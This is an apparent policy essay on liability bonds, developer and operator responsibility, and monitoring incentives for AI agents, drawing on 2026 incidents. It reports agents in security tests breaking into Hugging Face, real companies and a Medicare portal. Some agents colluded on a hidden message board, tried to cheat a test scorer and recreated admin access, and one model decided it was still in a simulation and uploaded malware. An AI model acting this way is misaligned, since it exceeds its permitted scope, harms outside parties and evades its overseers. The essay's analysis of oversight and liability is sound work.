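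Operators can, for example, test an agent repeatedly. If it gets through 300 independent trial jobs without a violation, its operator can be about 95% confident that the violation rate on jobs of that kind is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean jobs. No employer could ask that of an applicant, but an operator can run the trials in parallel. The result holds only for jobs like the ones in the trial, and the agent may behave differently when somebody attacks it or gives it a task it cannot complete.

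Kolt's argument is most convincing about human monitoring and least convincing about permissions. A rule about which tools an agent may call works as fast as the agent does, and nobody has to understand the agent's reasoning to apply it. But a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around the rule.

Kolt also quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that under ordinary agency law, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI agents, because a principal is less likely to be liable for an agent that acts on its own. Rather than control, Kolt would consider who was able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Strict forfeiture closes Oliver's loophole more simply, because the operator loses the bond whether or not it tried to control the agent.

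### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing, and they broke into Hugging Face. Few operators have more resources than OpenAI, and because it had developed the models, it could use every means of control described above, including retraining. No bond was at stake, but the case shows that even a capable operator can fail to control its agents.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to be isolated and turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

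| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to an internal software server | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses it had found |
| 7 July | | Resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the public internet | |
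| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 16–17 July | | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in |
| 19 July | Gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | Received an alert and began to investigate |
| 20 July | | Linked its agents to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 21 July | | Disclosed the incident publicly |
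| 23–29 July | | Shut down the remaining copies of the models involved |

Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had impossible tasks, which OpenAI had not intended.

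In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they also gave reasons for taking part, such as helping the other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board once the attack had picked up, over 90% quickly joined in. An operator that had tested these agents one at a time might have seen much less of this behaviour, because together the agents did things they probably could not have done alone.

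On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to the test, including the agents' use of an improvised message board, and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they found that the agents had taken over the server, and they acted the same day. But they restarted the tests within two days, while the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not appreciate the significance of the agents' communication. The agents first gained access to the internet on 8 July and carried out the break-in three days later, on 11 July. The alert that led to OpenAI's response came on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. Better monitoring might have helped in July, but the failure in June was a bad decision about activity that staff had already noticed, so more alerts would not necessarily have corrected it.

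OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. No independent party has determined which description is fairer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues, who were unpaid, spent six days in total at OpenAI. Their remit excluded the company's own investigation and planned remedies, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. The account of the alerts and the response therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

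Shutting the agents down also took more than a single command. On 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July the company believed it had stopped all work involving the family of models responsible, but it then found another copy running and shut it down on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model had also regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Stopping the earlier agents would not by itself have removed that material.

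OpenAI has estimated what its ordinary precautions would have done. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the instructions and harness from its commercial coding product cut their tendency to attack systems outside the test to under 1% of the original rate. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI examined. OpenAI has since begun monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it estimates would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

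If the first estimate is right, the precaution was very effective for its price. In the earlier model, an operator with k = 0.5 per $1,000 would need to spend about $9,200 to remove 99% of its risk, whereas OpenAI was already using these instructions and this harness elsewhere. A financial penalty could strongly influence an operator in that position, because it could adopt a cheap precaution. But the estimates come from the company whose agents caused the damage, and outsiders have not confirmed them. They may also be too optimistic for hundreds of agents that can encourage one another to join an attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

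OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The staff should then pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour would have been fast enough for an attack that took three days to develop, but would be far too slow for an agent that deletes a database. In early January 2026, only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, so most coding agents would have finished before anyone had to decide.

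Part of the problem had developed during training. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack and found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common during the run but became much more serious. OpenAI believes the behaviour grew out of training the model to collaborate with other agents through a purpose-built tool. It could review that training and change it for later models. An operator that rented the model could not have seen the trend, and could have protected itself only by restricting the agents or not running them.

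## What developers control and what deployers control

OpenAI both developed and operated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but most agents depend on several firms. The airline's booking agent uses a model trained by an AI company, and it may also depend on a cloud provider that hosts the model and a software vendor that built the harness. Only the airline posts the bond, but each of the other firms can also make a violation more or less likely.

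Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that this arrangement breaks agency law's assumption that one principal directs one agent. Outsiders can bribe or persuade a human agent, but they can't directly alter that person's reasoning. With an AI agent, the developer shapes the reasoning through training, and a stranger can redirect it by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads. The user sees almost none of this and can change little beyond the request.

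### Who can change what

Who can correct a cause of misconduct depends on how the operator gets the model. The operator may use an API, an interface that lets one program use another, to send requests to a model on the developer's computers. It may instead download "open weights", which the developer has published, and run its own copy. If the developer runs the agent itself, the developer is also the operator.

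| Cause of misconduct | Model reached through an API | Downloaded open weights | Agent run by its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | Developer | Developer, until release | Developer |
| Fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) | Operator, if the developer allows it | Operator | Developer |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of the model | Developer; operator can add more | Operator | Developer |
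| System prompt (standing instructions) | Operator | Operator | Developer |
| Tools and harness | Operator or its software vendor | Operator or its software vendor | Developer |
| Permissions | Operator and the owners of connected systems | Operator and the owners of connected systems | Developer and the owners of connected systems |
| User's instructions | User | User | User |

A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in its API model can fix it for every customer by retraining the model once, or it can withdraw the model. If it has published the weights, it can release a corrected version but can't replace copies already downloaded. The operator of a downloaded copy can retrain it and can also remove its safeguards. A penalty on that operator therefore falls on someone who can take most of the precautions still available, whereas an API customer has no control over training.

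The owners of connected systems matter most when an agent works inside somebody's account at a shop or a bank. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, model this case with three parties. The user invests in instructions and monitoring, the agent's provider in reliability and compliance, and the platform in measures such as fraud detection. If users have an unconditional right to send in agents, the provider invests too little in safety because other people bear part of the harm. If the platform can shut agents out whenever it likes, users and providers invest too little in making them work well. Zhang and Xu would require platforms to admit agents that meet a verifiable standard. A platform could make a posted bond one of the requirements, although their model does not test that.

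### The cheapest avoider of harm

An old principle in the economics of law is that the loss should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, trace it to a 1972 article by Calabresi and Melamed and think it often puts the loss on the AI provider. Users may be unable to detect a dangerous defect in an agent, or to correct one they do detect. Providers object that they can't predict what customers will do with the agent, so they would be accepting a risk of unknown size.

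Sometimes it is easy to tell whether the developer or the deployer is better placed to prevent a harm. Only Replit, as the deployer, could have kept its agent away from the live database. If a model obeys instructions hidden in web pages, one round of training by the developer may cost less than thousands of separate defences by its customers.

The principle gives no single answer when the best outcome needs precautions from more than one party. Herbosch argues that this is usual with AI agents, because the harm depends on how well the developer made the agent, how carefully the operator uses it and sometimes what the victim does. A doctor who checks every scan can prevent harm from a poor diagnostic model, but gains little from using it. Making the cheapest avoider pay for all the harm leaves the others with no reason to take precautions, even those worth the money.

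### A precaution that the operator's bond does not buy

In this invented example, a violation does $100,000 of harm and somebody always proves it. The operator can add an approval step for $2,000 a year. The developer can give the model extra training, which costs the developer $1,500 a year per operator.

| Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Chance of a violation | Expected harm | Total cost |
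|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Approval step only | $2,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Extra training only | $1,500 | 4% | $4,000 | $5,500 |
| Both | $3,500 | 1% | $1,000 | $4,500 |

Taking both precautions is cheapest overall. If the operator alone posts a $100,000 bond, it adds the approval step, which costs $2,000 and saves it $5,000 in expected forfeitures. The developer loses nothing when the agent misbehaves, so it skips the training, and the total cost is $7,000. The training would have prevented another $4,000 of expected harm for $1,500.

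Moving the whole bond to the developer, which can avoid the harm at lower cost here, brings the total down to $5,500. But the operator then has nothing to lose, so it skips an approval step that would have prevented $3,000 of harm for $2,000. Raising the operator's bond to $1 million would not help much. The training would then be worth $40,000 a year to the operator, but it would still have no access to the weights.

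The operator could pay the developer to do the training, much as Sykes' removal firm and its driver could shift losses between themselves by contract. Gabison and Xian, drawing on Ronald Coase's theory of such bargains, suggest that AI providers and users divide the risk this way once legislators and courts have made clear who bears it initially. Herbosch is less confident, because experiments have not supported the theory well and an operator can't judge what safer training is worth when even the developer can't fully predict how the model will behave.

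Having many customers creates another difficulty. If the training costs $1.5 million a year and the developer has 1,000 customers, each customer's share is $1,500. But one customer acting alone would have to spend $1.5 million to save $4,000, and each would rather wait for the others to pay. The developer could solve this by charging all customers $2,000 more for a safer model, if they believed it was safer.

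The same gap can arise between agents. Gabison and Xian point out that if only the orchestrator (the agent that assigns tasks to other agents) is liable, nobody has an incentive to improve those other agents.

### Splitting the loss

It seems natural to split the $100,000 between the two firms. Let s be the operator's share. If the developer has done the training, the approval step lowers the chance of a violation from 4% to 1% and prevents $3,000 of expected harm. The operator saves only its share of that, so it adds the step only if

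s × $3,000 ≥ $2,000, or s ≥ 66.7%.

If the operator has added the step, the training prevents $4,000 of expected harm. The developer therefore trains the model only if

(1 − s) × $4,000 ≥ $1,500, or 1 − s ≥ 37.5%.

The two shares add up to more than 104%, so no division of the $100,000 makes both precautions worthwhile. With an equal split, the developer does the training and the operator does nothing. Each firm pays the full cost of its own precaution but receives only part of the benefit. Splitting can still work when precautions are cheap relative to the losses they prevent. If the approval step had cost $1,000, an equal split would have been enough.

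Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of the firms. Gabison and Xian expect courts to use it when they can't determine who caused what, which is likely to happen often with groups of interacting agents. This protects the victim when one firm can't pay, but it doesn't fix the firms' incentives, because the victim collects only once and the firms may then divide the bill. If they divide it equally, the operator still leaves out the approval step.

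### Two bonds, or a conditional promise

The firms could instead post separate bonds that together exceed the harm. In the example, $67,000 from the operator and $38,000 from the developer would be just enough to make both precautions worthwhile. After a violation, the victim would receive $100,000 and the remaining $5,000 would have to go to someone else. If each firm posted the full $100,000, both would still take precautions, but together they would expect to forfeit $2,000 a year for $1,000 of expected harm, which would deter them from running some useful agents. Choosing the smaller amounts requires knowing fairly accurately what each precaution costs and achieves.

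Separate bonds also tie up a lot of the developer's money. With 10,000 operators, bonds of $38,000 each come to $380 million. At a 1% violation rate, the developer would forfeit about $3.8 million a year on average, which a common reserve of $10 million would cover. But the reserve would run out if a single fault in the model caused violations at thousands of operators in the same week.

Another solution is to let the operator's conduct determine who pays. Suppose the operator bears the whole loss if it left out the approval step, and the developer bears it otherwise. The operator then adds the step, because the step costs $2,000 and leaving it out would mean an expected loss of $4,000 even with a well-trained model. The developer therefore expects to bear the whole loss, so it does the training. Both parties take their precautions, and neither pays more than the amount of the harm.

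Herbosch recommends a similar arrangement, in which strangers harmed by an agent could claim against both its developer and its operator. The developer's liability would be close to strict. The operator would be liable for carelessness, and its duty of care would rise with how much it knows about the agent. For example, a hospital whose supplier has warned it that a model misreads one kind of scan should have a doctor check those scans. The developer then has a reason to explain its model, because a well-informed operator takes over more of the responsibility. But it also has a reason to warn of every conceivable failure, so a court would have to decide which warnings were useful.

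Herbosch thinks strict liability is too inflexible for operators, which is a reason not to use a bond they forfeit after every proven violation. He would also consider letting insurance schemes or public subsidies cover part of the loss when an agent benefits people who don't pay for it, such as future patients.

An indemnity contract, in which one firm promises to cover another's losses, can produce the same incentives with a single bond. The operator posts the full $100,000, and the developer agrees to reimburse any forfeiture as long as the approval step was running. The developer needs $2,500 a year to break even, $1,500 for the training and $1,000 for expected reimbursements. Managing alone costs the operator $7,000 a year, including $2,000 for the approval step, so it would pay the developer up to $5,000. Once the contract is signed, the operator doesn't have to check that the developer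 is doing the training, because the developer would lose money by stopping.

The log can show whether the operator met the condition, but fault in the developer's work is harder to establish. As Cheong and colleagues observe, the same harmful output could come from too little testing, a risk the firm knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off against another danger, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

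### What contracts and laws provide now

The twelve-month fee caps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms leave most of the loss with the operator. An operator that pays $1,000 a month can usually recover at most $12,000 from the developer. In the example, training that lowers the chance of a violation by four percentage points would save the developer $480, less than its $1,500 cost. The training would pay for itself only with customers that spend at least $37,500 a year. A cap agreed between the developer and the operator does not bind a stranger who sues the developer directly, but the stranger needs a legal ground to sue.

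American law has several grounds for holding firms liable for harm an AI agent causes, but it is uncertain how far they extend. Gabison and Xian explain that if a court treats an agent as a product, it usually applies strict liability, and the victim can sue any firm in the supply chain. If the court treats the agent as a service, it asks whether the provider took reasonable care. A firm that delegates work to an agent may separately be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it. Software has features of both a product and a service, so courts classify it case by case.

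Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In California, this largely closes Matthew Oliver's loophole for operators that give up control. The defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm or that somebody else was partly at fault, so the law leaves open how a developer and an operator should divide the loss.

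The European Union's AI Act assigns different duties to "providers", which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and "deployers", which use it. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, the provider must manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This split roughly matches who can change what, but regulators enforce it with fines, which do not compensate victims, and many ordinary agents are not high-risk. The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the EU had postponed them to December 2027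 and August 2028.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it took care. Cheong and colleagues note that courts may presume facts in the victim's favour where the manufacturer holds the information. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. An operator that only uses someone else's system is generally not a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the system.

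For harm that the directive covers, an operator's bond could therefore supply the half of the incentive that the law leaves out. The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files. It excludes purely financial losses and the loss of data used for business, so it would not help someone whose agent paid the wrong person, or a company whose agent deleted its customer database.

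### The breaches in Irregular's tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for developers, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic disclosed three breaches on 30 July, Meta one the following week, and Google confirmed three in September. OpenAI also had a breach in one of Irregular's tests, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular has confirmed all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue, and argues that people had mistaken one supplier's problem for four separate losses of control.

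Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one test, Irregular had chosen a fictional company name that matched a real website's address. When Claude had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one, extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.

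The two firms controlled different causes. Irregular built the environment and chose the target's name. Anthropic trained the models and wrote the prompt, which set no limits on where Claude could look. It also ran the tests without the filters and monitoring it applies to its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that either firm could have read the logs more thoroughly, and that checking every route to the internet beforehand or watching the tests live would have helped.

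Training also affected what the models did once they were connected. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and uploaded the package, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic cautions that these were three different tests, not a controlled comparison. Still, the results suggest that a developer's training can limit the damage from a contractor's mistake.

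Google's account is similar. TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* reports that Gemini reached three real companies that shared names with fictional targets. It guessed the passwords in one case and found working ones in a public database in the other two. Google says the model stopped in all three cases and that its testing partner has since changed its procedures.

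Meta blamed Irregular's configuration. *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and not a sandbox escape. The distinction affects how a loss should be divided, because a model defeating a sound barrier suggests its developer is responsible, while an open connection suggests that whoever set up the network is. Irregular later attributed the incidents to "human oversight" (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). It promised stricter procedures but maintained that full tests require some internet access, according to CyberScoop. If so, testers cannot always close every connection, and the model's own behaviour matters more.

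If Anthropic alone had posted a bond covering these tests, Irregular would have had no money at stake in checking the network, unless their contract passed the loss on to Irregular. If Irregular alone had posted it, Anthropic would have had less reason to clarify its prompt or improve the model. In Anthropic's tests, blocking the internet connection would probably have been enough on its own, which makes it easy for each firm to assume that the other has done it. Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and a firm that faced the whole loss would have a financial reason to do the same.

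A reserve posted by Irregular would also have had to cover several customers at once. Together, the four companies disclosed at least eight breaches from one underlying issue, so money set aside for one or two failures would have run out.

Nobody has publicly settled who owes what. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, noted in August that significant questions about legal liability remained unanswered. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that testing companies keep a dated record of every run, including the network rules in force, the list of targets, and the model and safeguards used. If a tester later finds a fault, its customers could require it to check which past runs were affected. The commentary is concerned with security, but the same record would help to divide a forfeited bond.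 If the contract promises an isolated environment, the tester was responsible for blocking the connection, and the record would show whether the connection was open when the model ran.

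## How liability can discourage operators from looking and reporting

An operator that reviews its agent's old runs may find violations that nobody else has noticed, and if it has posted a bond, finding them can cost it money. The earlier model of precautions left this out. It assumed that spending could lower the violation probability, q, without changing the attribution probability, d, but monitoring usually changes both. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that making a firm pay for its employees' crimes can therefore lead it to monitor them less.

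### Why a firm might prefer not to know

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) restates the argument for a firm whose employees own too little for fines to deter them. Monitoring makes employees who break the law more likely to be punished, so fewer of them do it, which saves the firm money. But monitoring also leaves a record of the violations that still occur. Prosecutors can subpoena the record, and employees may hand it over, sometimes for a reward. Under strict liability, the firm pays for every violation the authorities prove, so monitoring reduces the number of violations but makes each remaining one more likely to cost the firm money.

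Arlen and Kraakman use the example of a securities firm that could record its brokers' phone calls. If it doesn't record them, five brokers commit fraud and the authorities catch one in five, so the firm expects to pay one fine. If it does, only three commit fraud, but the authorities catch half of them, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines. The firm therefore expects to pay less if it doesn't record the calls, whatever the size of the fine.

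The argument needs some changes for AI agents. An agent that doesn't mind getting caught won't behave better because someone is watching, so monitoring helps only if the operator uses what it finds to restrict, retrain or replace the agent. The timing of monitoring also matters. A filter that blocks a forbidden deletion leaves no violation for anyone to prove, so it lowers q without raising d. Arlen and Kraakman call such measures "preventive" and think strict liability usually encourages them well enough. But liability can discourage an operator from checking work the agent has already done, which is how the operator learns what its filters missed.

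### An example with a $100,000 bond

Suppose an operator has posted a $100,000 bond on a job, and a violation would do $100,000 of harm. The figures are invented.

| | Without monitoring | With monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability (q) | 10% | 6% |
| Attribution probability (d) | 20% | 60% |
| Expected forfeiture (q × d × bond) | $2,000 | $3,600 |
| Expected harm | $10,000 | $6,000 |

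Monitoring prevents $4,000 of expected harm, but it adds $1,600 to the operator's expected forfeitures, on top of the cost of the monitoring itself. The added forfeitures grow with the bond, reaching an expected $16,000 for a $1 million bond.

Monitoring raises the operator's expected forfeiture whenever it increases d by a larger factor than it reduces q. Here d triples, while q falls by a factor of only about 1.7. If monitoring had raised d to 30% instead of 60%, the operator would expect to forfeit $1,800, which is $200 less than without monitoring. It would then monitor only if monitoring cost less than $200, although the harm prevented would justify spending up to $4,000. A bond twenty times as large would give the operator the right incentive to monitor, but the operator would then forfeit $36,000 on average for $6,000 of expected harm. Arlen and Kraakman show that this conflict is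 general. Under ordinary strict liability, a penalty large enough to produce the right amount of monitoring also makes the firm do too little business and spend too much on prevention.

The example also assumes that others will learn what the operator finds. If the operator could monitor in secret and d stayed at 20%, its expected forfeiture would fall to $1,200, and it would have a reason to monitor. A rule requiring operators to disclose everything they find can therefore reduce how much they find.

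Under Hua and colleagues' rule, a missing log counts against the operator. This stops the operator from hiding the evidence once a user has filed a claim, but it gives the operator no reason to search the sessions that nobody has complained about.

A penalty that an operator can suffer only once may also discourage monitoring. *Corporate Crime and Deterrence* (Hamdani and Klement, 2008) discusses the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which went out of business after a criminal conviction in 2002. The paper argues that a firm that can't eliminate misconduct may respond to such a threat by monitoring less, because it expects to be ruined either way. The same could happen with a bond that an operator loses in full on the first proven violation. Over 100 independent jobs, lowering the violation rate from 10% to 6% would prevent four violations on average. But the chance of at least one violation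 would fall only from almost 100% to 99.8%, so an operator with a $100,000 bond would reduce its expected loss by only about $200, even if every violation were proven. A separate payout for each violation avoids this problem, as long as the reserve is large enough to cover them all.

### Discounts for self-reporting

An obvious remedy is to let the operator keep part of the bond if it reports the violation itself. Let r be the discount. If the operator reports every violation that comes to light under monitoring, it expects to forfeit (1 − r) × $3,600. This is no more than the $2,000 it would lose without monitoring if

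r ≥ 1 − 2,000/3,600 ≈ 44.4%.

A discount of 45% would therefore remove the penalty on looking, but it would cover almost none of the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost $500 per job, the discount would have to be at least 58% to cover that too. The discount would also have to be larger if users were going to prove some of the violations anyway. Suppose users would prove 20% of violations and the operator would report another 40%. Because only the reported violations earn the discount, it would have to be two-thirds to bring the operator back to $2,000.

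Once the operator has found a violation, reporting it costs $55,000 with a 45% discount. If it says nothing and there is a 20% chance that someone else will prove the violation, it expects to lose $20,000. So the operator would rather keep quiet, even though the discount was large enough to make a policy of looking and reporting affordable. In general, if g is the chance that someone else will prove a violation the operator already knows about, the discount has to be at least 1 − g, which is 80% here. If g were 80%, the figure Arlen and Kraakman use in one example, a 20% discount would be enough. Signed logs that the user also holds should raise g, so the discount could be smaller.

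An operator that gets a large discount for reporting, and so forfeits only $20,000 for a $100,000 loss, may keep running an agent that does more harm than good. A discount available only to operators that report before anyone else finds the violation can also lead them to monitor too much, because they gain from reporting first even when it prevents no harm. Paying operators a reward for reporting would be riskier. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a firm could encourage misconduct in order to report it, and an operator could easily do this by giving its own agent a misleading instruction.

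### Other remedies and their weaknesses

**Adjusting the penalty to the chance of detection.** The standard penalty is the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. A court could recalculate it for each operator based on how closely the operator monitors. In the example, an operator that doesn't monitor would pay $500,000 for each proven violation, and one that does would pay about $167,000. Each violation would then cost the operator $100,000 on average whether or not it monitors, so preventing $4,000 of harm would save it $4,000. Arlen and Kraakman knew of no legal system that used this rule. A court would have to estimate how likely a violation was to be found after it had already been found. The rule also wouldn't make operators report violations, because an operator that reports is certain to pay when it might have paid nothing by staying silent.

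Under a **duty to monitor**, the operator loses its bond only if it failed to monitor properly. If it monitors properly, it owes nothing for what it finds, so it has no reason to avoid looking. Arlen and Kraakman think even a badly specified duty would produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability might produce none. But victims bear the remaining $6,000 of expected harm, and the operator has less reason to keep a dangerous agent switched off.

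A duty also invites sham compliance. An operator could buy a second model to review every tool call, send its alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads, and present the invoice as evidence of compliance after an accident. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) describes the history of corporate criminal law as a series of shifts in whether the corporation or its human agents bear the risk of liability. A compliance programme that exists mainly to shift that risk may do little to prevent harm. For AI agents, a better test of compliance would be how the operator responded to alerts, perhaps including some planted by an auditor.

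**Protected evidence.** The law could stop claimants from using an operator's own findings against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states gave firms some such protection for environmental audits. In the example, d would stay at 20% and monitoring would save the operator $800, still much less than the $4,000 of harm it prevents. The bond would have to be $500,000 to give the operator the full incentive, and some operators couldn't post that much. Arlen and Kraakman's main objection is that the protection also shields the employees responsible. They consider a narrower version that would let prosecutors use the findings against employees but not the firm, and doubt that any firm would trust prosecutors to ignore what they knew. When an AI agent does the work, there is no employee to prosecute, so their main objection is much weaker. But victims also need evidence, so a rule that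 protected the operator's review and left the original log available would be less damaging than one that protected both.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a composite rule that combines strict liability with duties to monitor, investigate and report. The firm always pays something for a violation, and pays much more if it neglected those duties. Under this rule, the operator in the example would forfeit $167,000 if it had monitored properly and reported what it found, and $500,000 otherwise. Its expected forfeitures would be $6,000 if it monitored and $10,000 if it didn't, and the $4,000 difference equals the harm that monitoring would prevent. If the operator found a violation that someone else had a 50% chance of proving, staying silent would cost it $250,000 on average, compared with $167,000 for reporting, so it would report.

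This solves most of the incentive problem in theory, but it requires the operator to lock up $500,000 to cover a $100,000 harm. Someone also has to judge whether the operator monitored well enough. If the operator must perform every duty to get the lower penalty, an operator that expects to fail at reporting has no reason to monitor either. Arlen and Kraakman would address this by reducing the penalty partly for each duty the operator performs.

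### Evidence on whether discounts work

The United States adopted a composite rule for corporate crime in 1991 through its federal Sentencing Guidelines for organisations. The Guidelines offered lower fines to firms that had effective compliance programmes, reported their crimes or cooperated with investigators. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that the reductions were too small to offset the higher chance of punishment that these steps created, especially for large firms whose managers had committed the crime.

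Her evidence includes a study she wrote with Cindy Alexander and Mark Cohen, which compared crimes by publicly held firms before and after the Guidelines. Total penalties rose, but the crimes lasted as long as before. If the discounts had led firms to find and report crimes sooner, the crimes should have become shorter. The result fits her argument but is only indirect evidence, because the length of a crime depends on much besides the firm's monitoring.

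Official data also show that on average only about one convicted firm a year had reported its own crime. Arlen takes this as a sign that most firms that come forward avoid conviction, though it could also mean that hardly any come forward. In 1999 the Justice Department began encouraging prosecutors not to charge firms that behaved well after a crime, a much larger benefit than the Guidelines offered. The data are also incomplete, and Arlen notes that Brandon Garrett, another legal scholar, found many convicted firms missing from them, including some that appeared to have reported themselves.

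Environmental law offers a more direct test. Under a policy that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted in 1995, a firm that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine entirely. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that firms disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often failures to file reports than illegal emissions. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement.

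Neither comparison shows what the firms found but didn't report. Still, the results roughly match what the formula for r predicts. Firms report the violations that cost them little, and they report more when they think the regulator may find out anyway. An operator with a generous discount might similarly report a hundred misaddressed emails but not one stolen database.

### Laws that require AI incident reports

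A legal duty to report adds a penalty for not reporting. The European Union, California and New York have each passed one for AI, but these duties apply mostly to developers and to severe events.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider; deployer must alert the provider | Serious incidents | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest disruptions |
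| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

The requirement in the high-risk row will have little practical effect until the EU's postponed high-risk rules apply. An airline whose booking agent cancels the wrong flights would probably have nothing to report under any of these laws.

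All the fixed deadlines start when the firm learns of the incident, so a firm that never looks for incidents never triggers them. A reporting duty on its own can therefore discourage monitoring, as a bond can. The EU partly addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after they go on sale. Another limitation is that the reports go to public authorities, which may not pass them on to whoever was harmed.

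### The Medicare portal

In 2026, OpenAI took months to discover that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website, and waited several more weeks to tell the government. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which bases its timeline on documents the government later released, reports that on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

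OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after finding it in a review of billions of old test and training runs. The company began that review after the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email about a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

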